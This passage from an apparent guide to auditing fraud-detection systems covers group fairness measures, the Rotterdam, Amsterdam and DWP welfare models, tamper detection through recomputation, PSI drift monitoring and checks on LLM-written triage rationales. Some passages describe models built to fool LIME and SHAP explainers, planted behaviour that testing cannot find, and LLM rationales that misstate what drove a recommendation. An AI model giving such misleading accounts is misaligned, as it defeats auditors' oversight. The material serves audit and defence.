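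An auditor can calculate flag rates on the day the model runs, but has to wait for the investigations to calculate the share of flags confirmed as fraud. The false-positive rate also requires the random sample. The sample is worth taking here because it shows that each group had about 480 fraudulent claims, so a difference in the amount of fraud cannot explain why group B got twice as many flags.

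### Why 21% and 12% suggest a lower bar

The agency's flags are right 21% of the time in group A and 12% in group B, so investigators look into 3.8 legitimate claims for each fraud they find in A, and 7.3 in B. If the agency required equally strong evidence to flag people in both groups, its flags should be right about equally often, so it seems to flag people in group B on weaker evidence.

A model that applies one threshold to everybody can still flag people in group B at a lower risk of fraud than people in group A. This happens if the same score corresponds to a lower risk in group B, for instance because a proxy raises B's scores by more than the fraud in that group justifies.

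But 21% and 12% are averages over all flagged claims, while the bar is the lowest risk at which a claim gets flagged. Suppose the agency flags every claim with a true risk of 10% or more in either group. In A, 500 of the flagged claims have a risk of 10% and 500 have a risk of 32%, which gives 50 + 160 = 210 frauds. In B, 1,800 have a risk of 10% and 200 have a risk of 30%, which gives 180 + 60 = 240. The bar is the same for both groups, but the confirmed shares are 21% and 12% because half of A's flagged claims are far above the bar, compared with a tenth of B's.

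Two groups can also have the same confirmation rate when the agency applies a lower risk threshold to one of them. If every flagged claim in group A has a 15% risk, while half of those in group B have a 5% risk and half have a 25% risk, investigators will confirm 15% in both groups. The auditor would see no gap, even though the agency is investigating some people in B at a third of the risk it requires in A.

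A better comparison uses only the claims that scored just above the threshold. If investigators confirm about 10% of those in both groups, the threshold probably represents the same level of risk in each. If they confirm 10% in A and 4% in B, the score overstates the risk in B. Few caseloads have enough borderline claims to settle this quickly. Even measuring the overall gap in confirmation rates takes a fair number of flags. If investigators confirm 21 of 100 flags in one group and 12 of 100 in the other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 19 percentage points. With the 1,000 and 2,000 flags in the example, it runs from 6 to 12.

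The comparison also depends on investigators applying the same standard to everyone. If they search harder in group B, or refuse its claims on weaker evidence, they will confirm more of B's flags and the gap will shrink.

### Tracing a gap to its features

Once the auditor has found a gap, she can use attributions to look for its source. If she computes every case's attributions against the same baseline, the difference between two groups' average scores equals the sum of the differences between their average attributions:

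s̄_B − s̄_A = Σⱼ ( φ̄ⱼ,B − φ̄ⱼ,A )

In the language example, the baseline is someone who has passed the test. Compared with that baseline, the test result adds an average of 4 points to foreign nationals' scores and 1 point to citizens' scores, so it accounts for 3 points of the gap in average scores. How much those 3 points affect flags depends on how many claims lie near the threshold, so the auditor should also give everybody the same test result, score the caseload again and recount the flags.

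She should change related features together, such as several columns that record language skills. She can then retrain the model without them and check how much confirmed fraud it would miss, because a feature that widens the gap without finding extra fraud is hard to defend.

### Rotterdam and the two copies of its caseload

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. The model combined 500 decision trees and had 315 inputs, including age, gender, languages and caseworkers' comments. In an average year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements. Inspectors visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

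The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting the material it needed to test Rotterdam's fraud detection model. The city released the source code, the list of variables and eventually the model file. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file with the charts also contained the actual data, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed the data by accident and later asked the journalists to delete it. They kept it for their analysis because they had decided, with legal advice, that this was in the public interest.

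The audit first compared the scores of existing groups, such as men and women. It then scored two copies of the data, one with everyone set to "man" and the other with everyone set to "woman". This second step is an invariance test run on every case at once, and it separates the effect of gender from the effects of other differences between men and women. A person counted as flagged if they scored above the 90th percentile of the training data.

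The two comparisons can give different answers. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the flagged as in the data. When the journalists changed the data so that everybody was a parent of one child, the over-representation fell to 1.09, so most of the excess came from things associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. For gender, the effect was larger when the journalists changed only that variable. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone moved the score by almost 0.02, because other differences between men and women partly cancelled the effect in the averages. When only gender was changed, women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

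Language had a larger effect. About 20 variables measured it in some way. Someone who had not passed the Dutch language requirement was more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as the same person recorded as having passed it 720 days earlier. When Lighthouse Reports changed all the proficiency variables together, the ratio was 2.22. Caseworkers were also less likely to write comments on the attitude of people with poor Dutch, and in one of the profiles tested, a missing comment raised the score slightly. The many recipients with a language code of 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, were also over-represented among those flagged.

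The journalists also combined characteristics. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. This figure deserves more caution than the others, because the journalists built both profiles partly from traits they already knew would raise or lower the score. Giving thousands of people the same profile also creates some implausible cases, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler. The journalists repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

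The journalists could show only that the score depended on gender and language, not that flags on women or migrants were wrong more often. Rotterdam did not release the fraud labels, so they could not compare error rates or the share of flags confirmed as fraud between groups.

There were other reasons to distrust the scores. Age affected them more than any other variable, with younger people scoring higher, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have included about 880. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. By the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. If this means it raised the share of investigations that found a broken rule from 21% to about 32%, about two thirds of the people investigated had still done nothing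 wrong, and the label covered honest mistakes as well as fraud.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it now considered the language variables an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. Yet the city confirmed that it had not used a script in the model's code that checked for over-representation by gender, age, district and relationship status. The Rainforest Journalism Fund links the suspension to outside auditors, who had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results.

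### Amsterdam's correction and its pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations overall, with a larger share of them finding something. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model, and none of its 15 features was gender, nationality or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

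The city also gave outsiders much better access. It responded to a records request from Lighthouse Reports immediately with code and documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. This gave the journalists the outcomes by group, which they had lacked in Rotterdam, but they had to trust the city's numbers. The city could not exactly reproduce its earlier split of the data, and some figures differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, but the overall pattern was the same.

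For the first version of the model, the four measures were:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags confirmed | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants. The fourth, the share of flags confirmed, is worse for Dutch applicants and taken alone would suggest a lower bar for flagging them. All four can be correct because, on these figures, reviewers judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications to be worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. It is uncertain whether this difference reflects the applications or the reviewers, since the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

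The measures are tied together by an identity. If r is the share of a group's applications that deserve investigation, c the share of flags confirmed and t the share of deserving applications that the model catches, then

false-positive rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − c) / c × t

When r differs between two groups, a model that makes any wrong flags cannot have the same c, the same t and the same false-positive rate in both. The city therefore had to choose a measure, and it equalised wrong flags as a share of each group to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. It rejected the confirmed share because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on efficiency.

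By that standard, the first model did badly. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers the model was supposed to replace had shown a smaller bias in a different direction. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemingly less likely to wrongly investigate foreign nationals than Dutch nationals.

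The city then changed how much each training example counted. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse for the rest. This weakened the link in the training data between a non-Western background and being labelled as worth investigating. After retraining, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost closed. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were confirmed grew substantially, and so did the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct.

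Lighthouse Reports overstates the case by calling this outcome mathematically guaranteed. The identity rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. Reweighting the same data gives the model no new information with which to do that.

The City of Amsterdam cited the bias analysis in its public register as an advantage of the planned pilot. From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the bias the city had set out to correct. Investigations mostly increased, but the chance that one would find something barely changed. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project. According to the Pulitzer Center,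 officials had found that the system was still neither fair nor effective.

The model probably flagged too many applications because its threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training examples were labelled "worth investigating", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the real population. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it could be chance. If a three-month pilot had wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men from groups of equal size, the 95% interval for the ratio of women to men would run from about 0.9 to 1.6. It had also become impossible to compare the model with caseworkers, because it had replaced them completely. A comparison would still have been possible if caseworkers had kept handling a random share of applications.

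A council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the plan when the city consulted it, according to Lighthouse Reports. The readable model gave the council and the auditors something specific to argue about, but only the counts, and not the model's 15 curves, showed who would be wrongly flagged in the summer of 2023.

### DWP's own audits of Universal Credit advances

DWP keeps its advances model secret, so only DWP has been able to run a full audit. Its February 2024 analysis became public when the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained a redacted copy. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the 11 pages reported statistically significant disparities in who was referred and in the outcomes for every characteristic analysed (age, disability, marital status and nationality). The redactions hid which ages and nationalities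 were worse affected.

DWP replied that the disparities raised no immediate concern of discrimination or unfair treatment, because an employee always makes the decision. It expected some of the disparities by age and disability, since it already associated those groups with higher rates of Universal Credit payments. It had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but said the same safeguards covered everyone. Computer Weekly asked whether it had studied automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests, and got no answer. DWP does not tell employees that the model sent them the case, which is one protection against this bias.

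In *Department for Work and Pensions*, the minister Western (2024) refused to publish an earlier equality assessment, saying that publication would make the model less effective against fraud. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department promised to publish its analysis of bias after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The assessment that followed in July 2025 covers a year of requests. For each group, the department divided the referral rate by a comparison group's rate, and did the same with the share of referrals in which an employee refused payment.

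| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Confirmed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

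All the differences are statistically significant except the 0.97. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more troubling than the ratio of 49 for those over 65, who can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct only slightly more than half as often as referrals of the younger group.

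DWP treats it as a good sign when both ratios are on the same side of 1, and as a reason to explore further when they aren't. Couples and people who reported an illness pass this test because the model referred them less often and employees also confirmed a smaller share of those referrals. But a low confirmed ratio suggests a lower bar for referral, however often the group is referred. A referred couple was about a quarter as likely as a referred single claimant to be refused payment. DWP's assessment lists this as a good outcome, although it is the widest gap of its kind in the table apart from the one for the tiny group over 65.

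Nationality is the opposite case. Employees confirmed referrals of non-UK and UK nationals about equally often, so there is no sign in the confirmed shares of a lower threshold for either group, though equal averages can hide one. Legitimate claimants were still affected unequally. If the model refers a group 2.27 times as often and is right about equally often, wrong referrals are also about 2.3 times as common as a share of that group's requests. By the measure Amsterdam chose, this gap is wider than either of the gaps the city tried to correct. Each wrong flag probably does less harm than in Amsterdam, since DWP reports a median delay of one day.

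The department argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble honest requests from some group. This reasonably explains why the model flags honest people, but it does not make those flags more accurate.

Large parts of the caseload remain unexamined. DWP could measure only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because fewer than 70% of the claimants referred as high-risk had given usable answers to its optional equality questions. The 2025 assessment concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal and that the model should keep running. DWP still planned to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and then repeat the analysis.

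IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) also considered nationality. It is a decision by the watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain. DWP showed IMA staff classified information, which satisfied them that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that European citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage and took no further action. Its published reasons do not explain how this fits with the referral ratio of 2.27 for all non-UK nationals, though Europeans may have fared better than that average. Checking the list of inputs cannot settle whether Europeans were disadvantaged, because a model can treat nationalities differently through other features.

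### The model for selecting Universal Credit reviews

The model that DWP was testing in late 2026 could affect people already receiving Universal Credit, not just those asking for an advance. It would help select claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether someone is getting the right amount. IBTimes UK reports that Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Staff would still decide every case, and some of the selection criteria would stay confidential.

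The Administrative Fairness Lab objects that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals. The 2025 figures for the advances model do not show this pattern for disability, at least if reported illness is a guide. Claimants who reported an illness were referred about a third as often as others, and the problem there was the accuracy of the flags.

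DWP can audit the new model before relying on it. Reviews already produce outcomes, so the department could take the lab's figure of 21% with a payment error and break it down by group. It would first have to separate the kinds of error, because a review can also find an underpayment, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. Counting an underpayment as a confirmed fraud flag would make the model look more accurate than it is. To estimate how many errors the model misses in each group, the department would also have to review a random sample of other claims.

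## Detecting manipulated decisions and unexplained change

Counting flags by group only works if the records are genuine. If an employee cleared some flags and edited the log before an audit, the auditors' totals would be wrong and they would have no way of telling. Auditors also need checks for deliberate changes, which, unlike ordinary mistakes, someone may have tried to hide.

### Inputs, training data and the system itself

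Someone can manipulate decisions through the inputs, the training data or the system itself, which includes the model file, the threshold, the analysts' overrides and the records.

Explanations and replays do not reveal false inputs. If a claimant overstates her rent, an investigator has to compare the claim with outside evidence, such as the tenancy agreement. The comparison shows that the figure is wrong, but not whether the claimant lied or a clerk mistyped it. Across a caseload, an unusually large number of cases just below the threshold may mean that people are adjusting their details to avoid being flagged.

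False labels are harder to notice. If someone marks fraudulent payments as legitimate, the next model learns to give similar payments low scores, and those scores do come from the approved model. A bank can check for this by keeping a dated copy of every label with its source, then comparing that copy with the training data. A chargeback, a customer report or an investigation should support each changed label. Someone outside the labelling team should also re-examine a random sample of cases, including those marked legitimate. These checks can identify unsupported labels, but such labels can also result from honest mistakes or from the common practice of labelling every blocked payment as fraud.

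The evidence is often ambiguous, so it helps to decide in advance how to interpret it. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) does this for the labels of credit-risk models. It interprets several signals together under seven rules, which the researchers fixed before running the official experiments. One rule applies when the result is stable and the check has caught the problem in a positive control, a test known to contain it. Without a positive control, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the labels are sound or the check is too weak.

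The auditor compares the running system with the approved version. A fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the model file has changed since approval. The threshold's history should match the approved settings. The auditor should also count overrides by analyst and by receiving account. If one analyst has released 30 payments to the same new account, someone should review them, although the account may belong to a school collecting money for a trip.

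### Recomputing past decisions

Replaying stored cases can expose tampering as well as erratic behaviour if the auditor controls the sample and the copy of the model. She first draws random cases from the bank's payment ledger, because the fraud team's log would omit any case that someone had deleted. For each case, she retrieves the stored features, the recorded model version, and the threshold and fixed rules approved for that date. She then scores the case, works out what the decision should have been, and compares it with the logged decision and with what happened to the money.

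| What does not match | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Stored features and the source records | The inputs, or the software that computes the features |
| Recomputed score and logged score | The model file, the log, or a release that nobody recorded |
| Score and decision | The threshold, a fixed rule or an override |
| Logged decision and what happened to the money | An edited log, or an action taken outside the system |

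Suppose an employee raised the threshold from 60 to 70 for a week. A payment that scored 65 that week went through, although the approved threshold would have blocked it. If he edited the log afterwards to show a score of 55, recomputing the score would expose the edit. If he also changed the stored features to produce a score of 55, the recomputed score would match, and only a comparison with the source records or with a copy he couldn't edit would reveal the change.

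If someone has tampered with a share q of decisions, and recomputation exposes every tampered decision it covers, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of decisions tampered with | Chance of detection with 400 cases | With 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 4% | 26% |

If 1,000 of a million payment decisions (0.1%) have been altered, a sample of 400 would miss all of them two times out of three. If the tampering continues at that rate, checking a fresh sample of 400 every month raises the chance of detecting it to 70% after three months and 99% after a year. But an insider who protects a single account may need to change only ten decisions, and no sample of reasonable size is likely to include one of them.

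Many models run fast enough that there is no need to sample the scores. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) scored payments with 500 trees on a laptop in 3.3 to 4.5 microseconds each, or about four seconds per million. If the stored features are easy to retrieve, a bank with a similar model could recompute every score and keep the sample of 400 for work that needs people, such as checking features against source records.

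The first run will probably turn up harmless mismatches, such as those caused by a rule change that someone approved but forgot to record. The team should still trace each one, because a manipulated decision is easy to hide among many unexplained mismatches.

### Measuring a change in the reasons

Recomputation checks decisions one by one. Monitoring the reasons for flags can reveal a change that affects many decisions, even if every record is consistent. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives a synthetic example of a fraud model that catches as much fraud as before but starts to decline payments because of a feature that is a proxy for a protected characteristic.

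Suppose a shop records the main reason for each flag. Last month "new device" led 30% of flags, and this month it leads 45%. The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the two distributions differ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of flags in category i in the reference period, pᵢ is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. With two categories, "new device" and "anything else", the calculation is

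(0.45 − 0.30) × ln(0.45 / 0.30) + (0.55 − 0.70) × ln(0.55 / 0.70) = 0.061 + 0.036 = 0.097

By convention, teams treat a PSI below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as worth investigating, and anything higher as a major shift. The PSI for the rise in new-device flags is almost exactly 0.1, the level at which teams would start investigating.

The PSI depends on how the shop categorizes the reasons. If it lists the other reasons separately and they all shrink in proportion, the PSI stays at 0.097. If all 15 points come from "unusual amount", which falls from 25% to 10%, the PSI doubles to 0.20. A rare category can also have a large effect. A reason that goes from 1 flag in 1,000 to 20 adds 0.057, nearly as much as the 150 extra new-device flags in 1,000. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such category can dominate the index and cause false alarms.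 In fraud, though, a rare reason that suddenly becomes twenty times as common may be the first sign of a new scheme, so the team should look at each category's contribution as well as the total.

The customary levels also ignore the number of cases. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe such rules of thumb as difficult to justify statistically. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the distribution of the PSI when nothing has changed, which is approximately

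χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m)

B is the number of categories, and n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With two categories, the PSI exceeds 3.84 × (1/n + 1/m) by chance alone about 5% of the time. With 1,000 flags in each month, this limit is 0.008, so a PSI of 0.097 clearly reflects a real change. With 50, the limit is 0.15, so a PSI of 0.097 could easily be due to chance.

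When there are many flags, a PSI alert level of 0.1 can miss a change that matters. If a bank has 5,795 flags each month and the share whose main reason is a new device rises from 30% to 33%, that adds about 170 such flags a month. The PSI is only 0.004, but that is three times the limit for changes due to chance.

Small samples cause the opposite problem, false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) monitored 14 features of census data for 30 simulated days with no real change, using an alert level of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 cases, on one or two days with 200, and on none with 300 or more. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each period and at least five expected cases in each category. The PSI is also undefined if a category is empty in either period. A small fraud team should therefore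 compare months rather than days and merge its rarest reasons.

### New fraud, a broken feed or interference

The PSI does not show why the reasons changed. Before looking for a cause, the shop should check the counts behind the percentages. A rise from 30% to 45% could mean that new-device flags rose from 300 to 450 out of 1,000. It could also mean that they stayed at 300 while the total fell to 667, because some other kind of flag became rarer. In that case, the team should ask why those other flags became rarer.

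If new-device flags really have increased, the team can run last month's model, with last month's threshold and background data, on this month's cases. If the increase disappears, it came from a change to the system, which may be an approved release or a routine refresh of the background data. If nobody approved the change, the team should treat it as possible interference.

If the increase remains, the cases or the data about them have changed, and the next step is to look at some of the devices. The typical signs are:

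| | New fraud pattern | Broken data feed | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the devices really new? | Yes | No, customers have used them before | Either |
| When did it start? | Often over several days | At one moment, often with a software update | With a change that nobody approved |
| Which cases does it affect? | Those with a payee, merchant or method in common | Everyone using one app or browser, including people with low scores | Often those that benefit one person or business |
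| Share of flags confirmed as fraud | Steady or higher | Lower | Depends on the change |
| Recomputation with the approved model | Matches | Matches | Often fails to match |

No single row is decisive. An organised gang can start overnight, and someone who deliberately interferes with a data feed will produce the pattern in the middle column until an engineer finds out who changed the feed. The launch of a popular phone produces an innocent pattern that fits none of the columns, in which the devices really are new and the share of flags confirmed as fraud falls.

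Du Pisanie and colleagues give a credit example of how a measurement can change while the risk stays the same. A scorecard treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. A new lender checks the whole population for marketing, which adds an enquiry to everybody's record. Everyone now looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Population stability measures cannot distinguish this from a real change in customers, so someone has to find out where the numbers came from.

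Checking 50 devices against the shop's order history takes an afternoon, but the share of flags confirmed as fraud may not be known for weeks.

### Why stable reasons are not enough

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that changes in attributions can be more informative than changes in the inputs or scores. One advantage is that attributions give little weight to inputs the model barely uses. But they cannot detect a change in what an input indicates about fraud. If thieves start using customers' own phones, a familiar device is no longer good evidence that a transaction is legitimate, yet an unchanged model gives it the same attribution as before.

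A model's explanations can also stay the same while its performance gets much worse. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to several datasets, none of them about fraud, and compared TreeSHAP's top features before and after. For a random forest on synthetic data, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but the top five features stayed in the same order. In data on criminal defendants, noise in the age and race fields raised the false-positive rate from 38% to 70% for a protected group and from 10% to 36% for the comparison group. TreeSHAP's explanations stayed largely stable, and accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group.

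Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors and raising an alert when any of them detects a change. Their system raised an alert in all 22 tests, including one in which the AUC fell by only 0.01 percentage points. But the data had changed in every test, so the results do not show how often the system would raise an alert when nothing had changed. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that people may start to ignore the alerts.

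When a team monitors a fraud model's explanations, the change it detects depends on which payments it includes. Wu measured how feature importance changed from month to month in synthetic card payments, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. With a fixed model, the average distance was 0.012 for all payments, 0.043 for the 1% with the highest scores and 0.057 for confirmed fraud. A chart of all payments would therefore have hidden most of the change in the cases that analysts care about.

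Part of this difference is probably noise. Smaller samples give larger distances, and there were only 258 to 592 fraud cases a month, compared with 2,000 sampled payments for the whole caseload. When Wu used 1,000 payments instead of 2,000, the distance for all payments rose from 0.012 to 0.017. If that trend continued, 400 ordinary payments would give about 0.027, roughly half the figure for fraud. Monitoring the cases that analysts review is still sensible advice, but the team should compare samples of equal size.

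Retraining the model every month increased the distance to 0.074 for fraud and 0.037 for all payments. Wu used the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, so some of the increase may have come from changes in how the trees were arranged rather than in what the model had learned.

An explanation is also specific to the model version that produced the score. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested an isolation forest, a model that looks for unusual cases without using fraud labels, on the IEEE-CIS payments. The test replaced the top five features in an explanation with typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. An updated model's score changed by about 4% when the features came from its own explanations, about 3% when they came from the previous model's explanations, and 0.2% when they were chosen at random. The old explanations were still useful,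 but about a quarter less faithful to the updated model.

In the unchanged model, feature rankings in neighbouring periods correlated at 0.81 to 0.83, but this measure of faithfulness fell by 9% over the four periods. Ozechi concludes that stable rankings do not guarantee faithful explanations. If a customer complains in June about a payment blocked in March, the bank should explain the block using the model and background data from March, so it has to keep both.

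### The access an auditor needs

Some misleading explanations are deliberate, unlike the failures above. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone can build a model so that standard explainers give harmless reasons for its discriminatory decisions. Theoretical work in cryptography also shows that, under standard assumptions, some planted behaviour cannot be found by any practical amount of testing.

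Using two explainers is only a partial defence. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) found in *SHLIME* that a combination of LIME and SHAP was harder to fool than either alone, but it still failed in some tests, and they describe their comparison as limited. Counts of real decisions are harder to disguise, because a misleading explanation doesn't change whom the model flags. An auditor who compares how often the model flags different groups may therefore find discrimination that the explanations hide.

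An auditor who can only send test cases to a system and read the answers cannot be sure that the same model decides customers' cases. She needs the deployed model file, its training data and code, the threshold history and an unedited log of real decisions. Outsiders have none of this for DWP's advances model, so they cannot recompute any of its decisions. Banks can face the same problem with a supplier. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* proposes that contracts give the buyer a protected environment for rerunning the supplier's decision system on altered inputs. It considers the supplier's own statement of which version is running necessary but not sufficient.

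Version control has to cover everything that can change a decision, including the feature software, fixed rules and threshold. The same proposal adds the cost ratio behind the threshold. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking a payment is worthwhile when its probability of fraud exceeds

cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a missed fraud)

If a wrong block costs £10 and a missed fraud £90, the threshold is 10%. If someone halves the assumed cost of a wrong block to £5, the threshold falls to about 5%, and the bank blocks more legitimate customers even though the model is the same. A record of model versions would not show this change, so the proposal calls for a separate history of the cost ratio.

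It also recommends that a team other than the one responsible for the model's accuracy approve that ratio. A fraud manager whose bonus depends on reducing losses has a reason to give too little weight to customers blocked by mistake. The checks should have the same separation, so people who can change the model or threshold should not choose which cases are recomputed or be able to edit the auditor's copy of the log.

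Validators should also keep a few hundred test cases that the developers have never seen and run them through the live system every day with fixed inputs. The scores should change only after a recorded release. These tests will catch a replaced model file if the new model scores any of the cases differently, but they will probably miss a change that affects only one account. As a positive control for recomputation, validators can put a few altered records into a copy of the log and check whether recomputation finds them.

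Since testing can't rule out planted behaviour, a bank also needs to know who trained its model and on what data. If the bank has the archived data, code and random seed, it can retrain the model and compare the result with the file it was given. The retrained model would still learn from any false labels in the archive.

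## Checking language models that triage alerts and write the reasons

In the systems described so far, a model produces a score and a separate method explains it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can do both. It reads an alert together with the customer's file and the bank's policies, recommends dismissing the alert or escalating it to an investigator, and writes a rationale. The rationale is also the model's output, and it reads just as smoothly when it leaves out what led to the recommendation.

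Suppose an account receives six payments of £1,500 in one afternoon and sends £8,800 abroad that evening. The model recommends escalation and writes that the customer received £9,000 and moved nearly all of it within hours, which fits the bank's description of a mule account. It cites transaction records T1 to T7 and policy document P4. A validator can check whether those records exist and contain those facts, and whether the figures add up. She can also run the model again to see whether it gives the same answer, and remove the transfer abroad to see whether it still recommends escalation.

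### How well stated reasons match the model's behaviour

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models tables of financial data and asked them to estimate the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay, or that a finance worker's licence would lapse. The researchers also asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answers with the features' SHAP values. Guessing would match a third of the time. On average, the models' answers matched for 25% to 50% of features when they gave only a label, and for 29% to 57% when they also wrote an explanation. The researchers suspect that the models relied on what the feature names suggested rather than on how the features affected their own predictions.

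These percentages don't transfer directly to a triage system. The models had at most 9 billion parameters and were only slightly better than chance at most of the predictions. They answered questions about features in general, without seeing a case. The SHAP values may also be unreliable, because the background data was five K-Means centres, a shortcut that changed many explanations in tests by Hwang and colleagues. But the suspected cause applies to fraud as well. Any large language model has learned from its training text that rapid transfers abroad suggest money laundering, and it can write this whether or not the transfers affected its recommendation.

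*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the explanations language models give for their own decisions are unlikely to come from introspection. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier findings that even step-by-step reasoning can mislead readers about how a model reached its answer.

However, a rationale that disagrees with SHAP may still be correct. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) tested models that rate teaching from lesson transcripts. SHAP and the language models' own rankings could both identify sentences whose removal changed the rating, though the language models did so less consistently. The two methods agreed very little about which sentences mattered. Removing the evidence a rationale cites and rerunning the model is therefore a more direct test than comparing two explanations.

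### Checking the records and the arithmetic

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system in which a language model triages anti-money-laundering alerts and writes a rationale for each. For each alert, the system collects policies, customer details, the rule that raised the alert, transactions and similar past cases. Each record has a fixed identifier and a date. Every paragraph of the rationale must cite at least one record, and the model must list supporting evidence separately from evidence that contradicts its view or is missing.

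An automatic verifier then looks up each citation and compares the amounts, dates and order of events with the stored records. If it finds an error, it sends the details back to the model, which writes a new version. For the mule account, the verifier would find T1 to T7, add up the six payments and check that the transfer came after them. It should also check that policy P4 was in force that day. Ordinary software should do the sums, because a second language model might repeat the first one's mistake.

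The bank should keep the model's rejected drafts. If the model first wrote that the customer had received £19,000, then corrected this to £9,000 but still recommended escalation with the same confidence, the amount may not have mattered much to the recommendation.

These checks catch false statements but not omissions. For example, a rationale could pass even if it left out a note in the file that the customer had told the bank she was buying a house abroad. A validator can test for this by adding such a note to a copy of the file and seeing whether the model mentions it.

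A valid citation also doesn't show that the model based its decision on the cited record. The transfer in T7 happened, but the model may have recommended escalation because of the customer's surname, or because the alert was titled "suspected mule". The rationale would be the same in either case, and its citations would all be correct.

### Running the same alert several times

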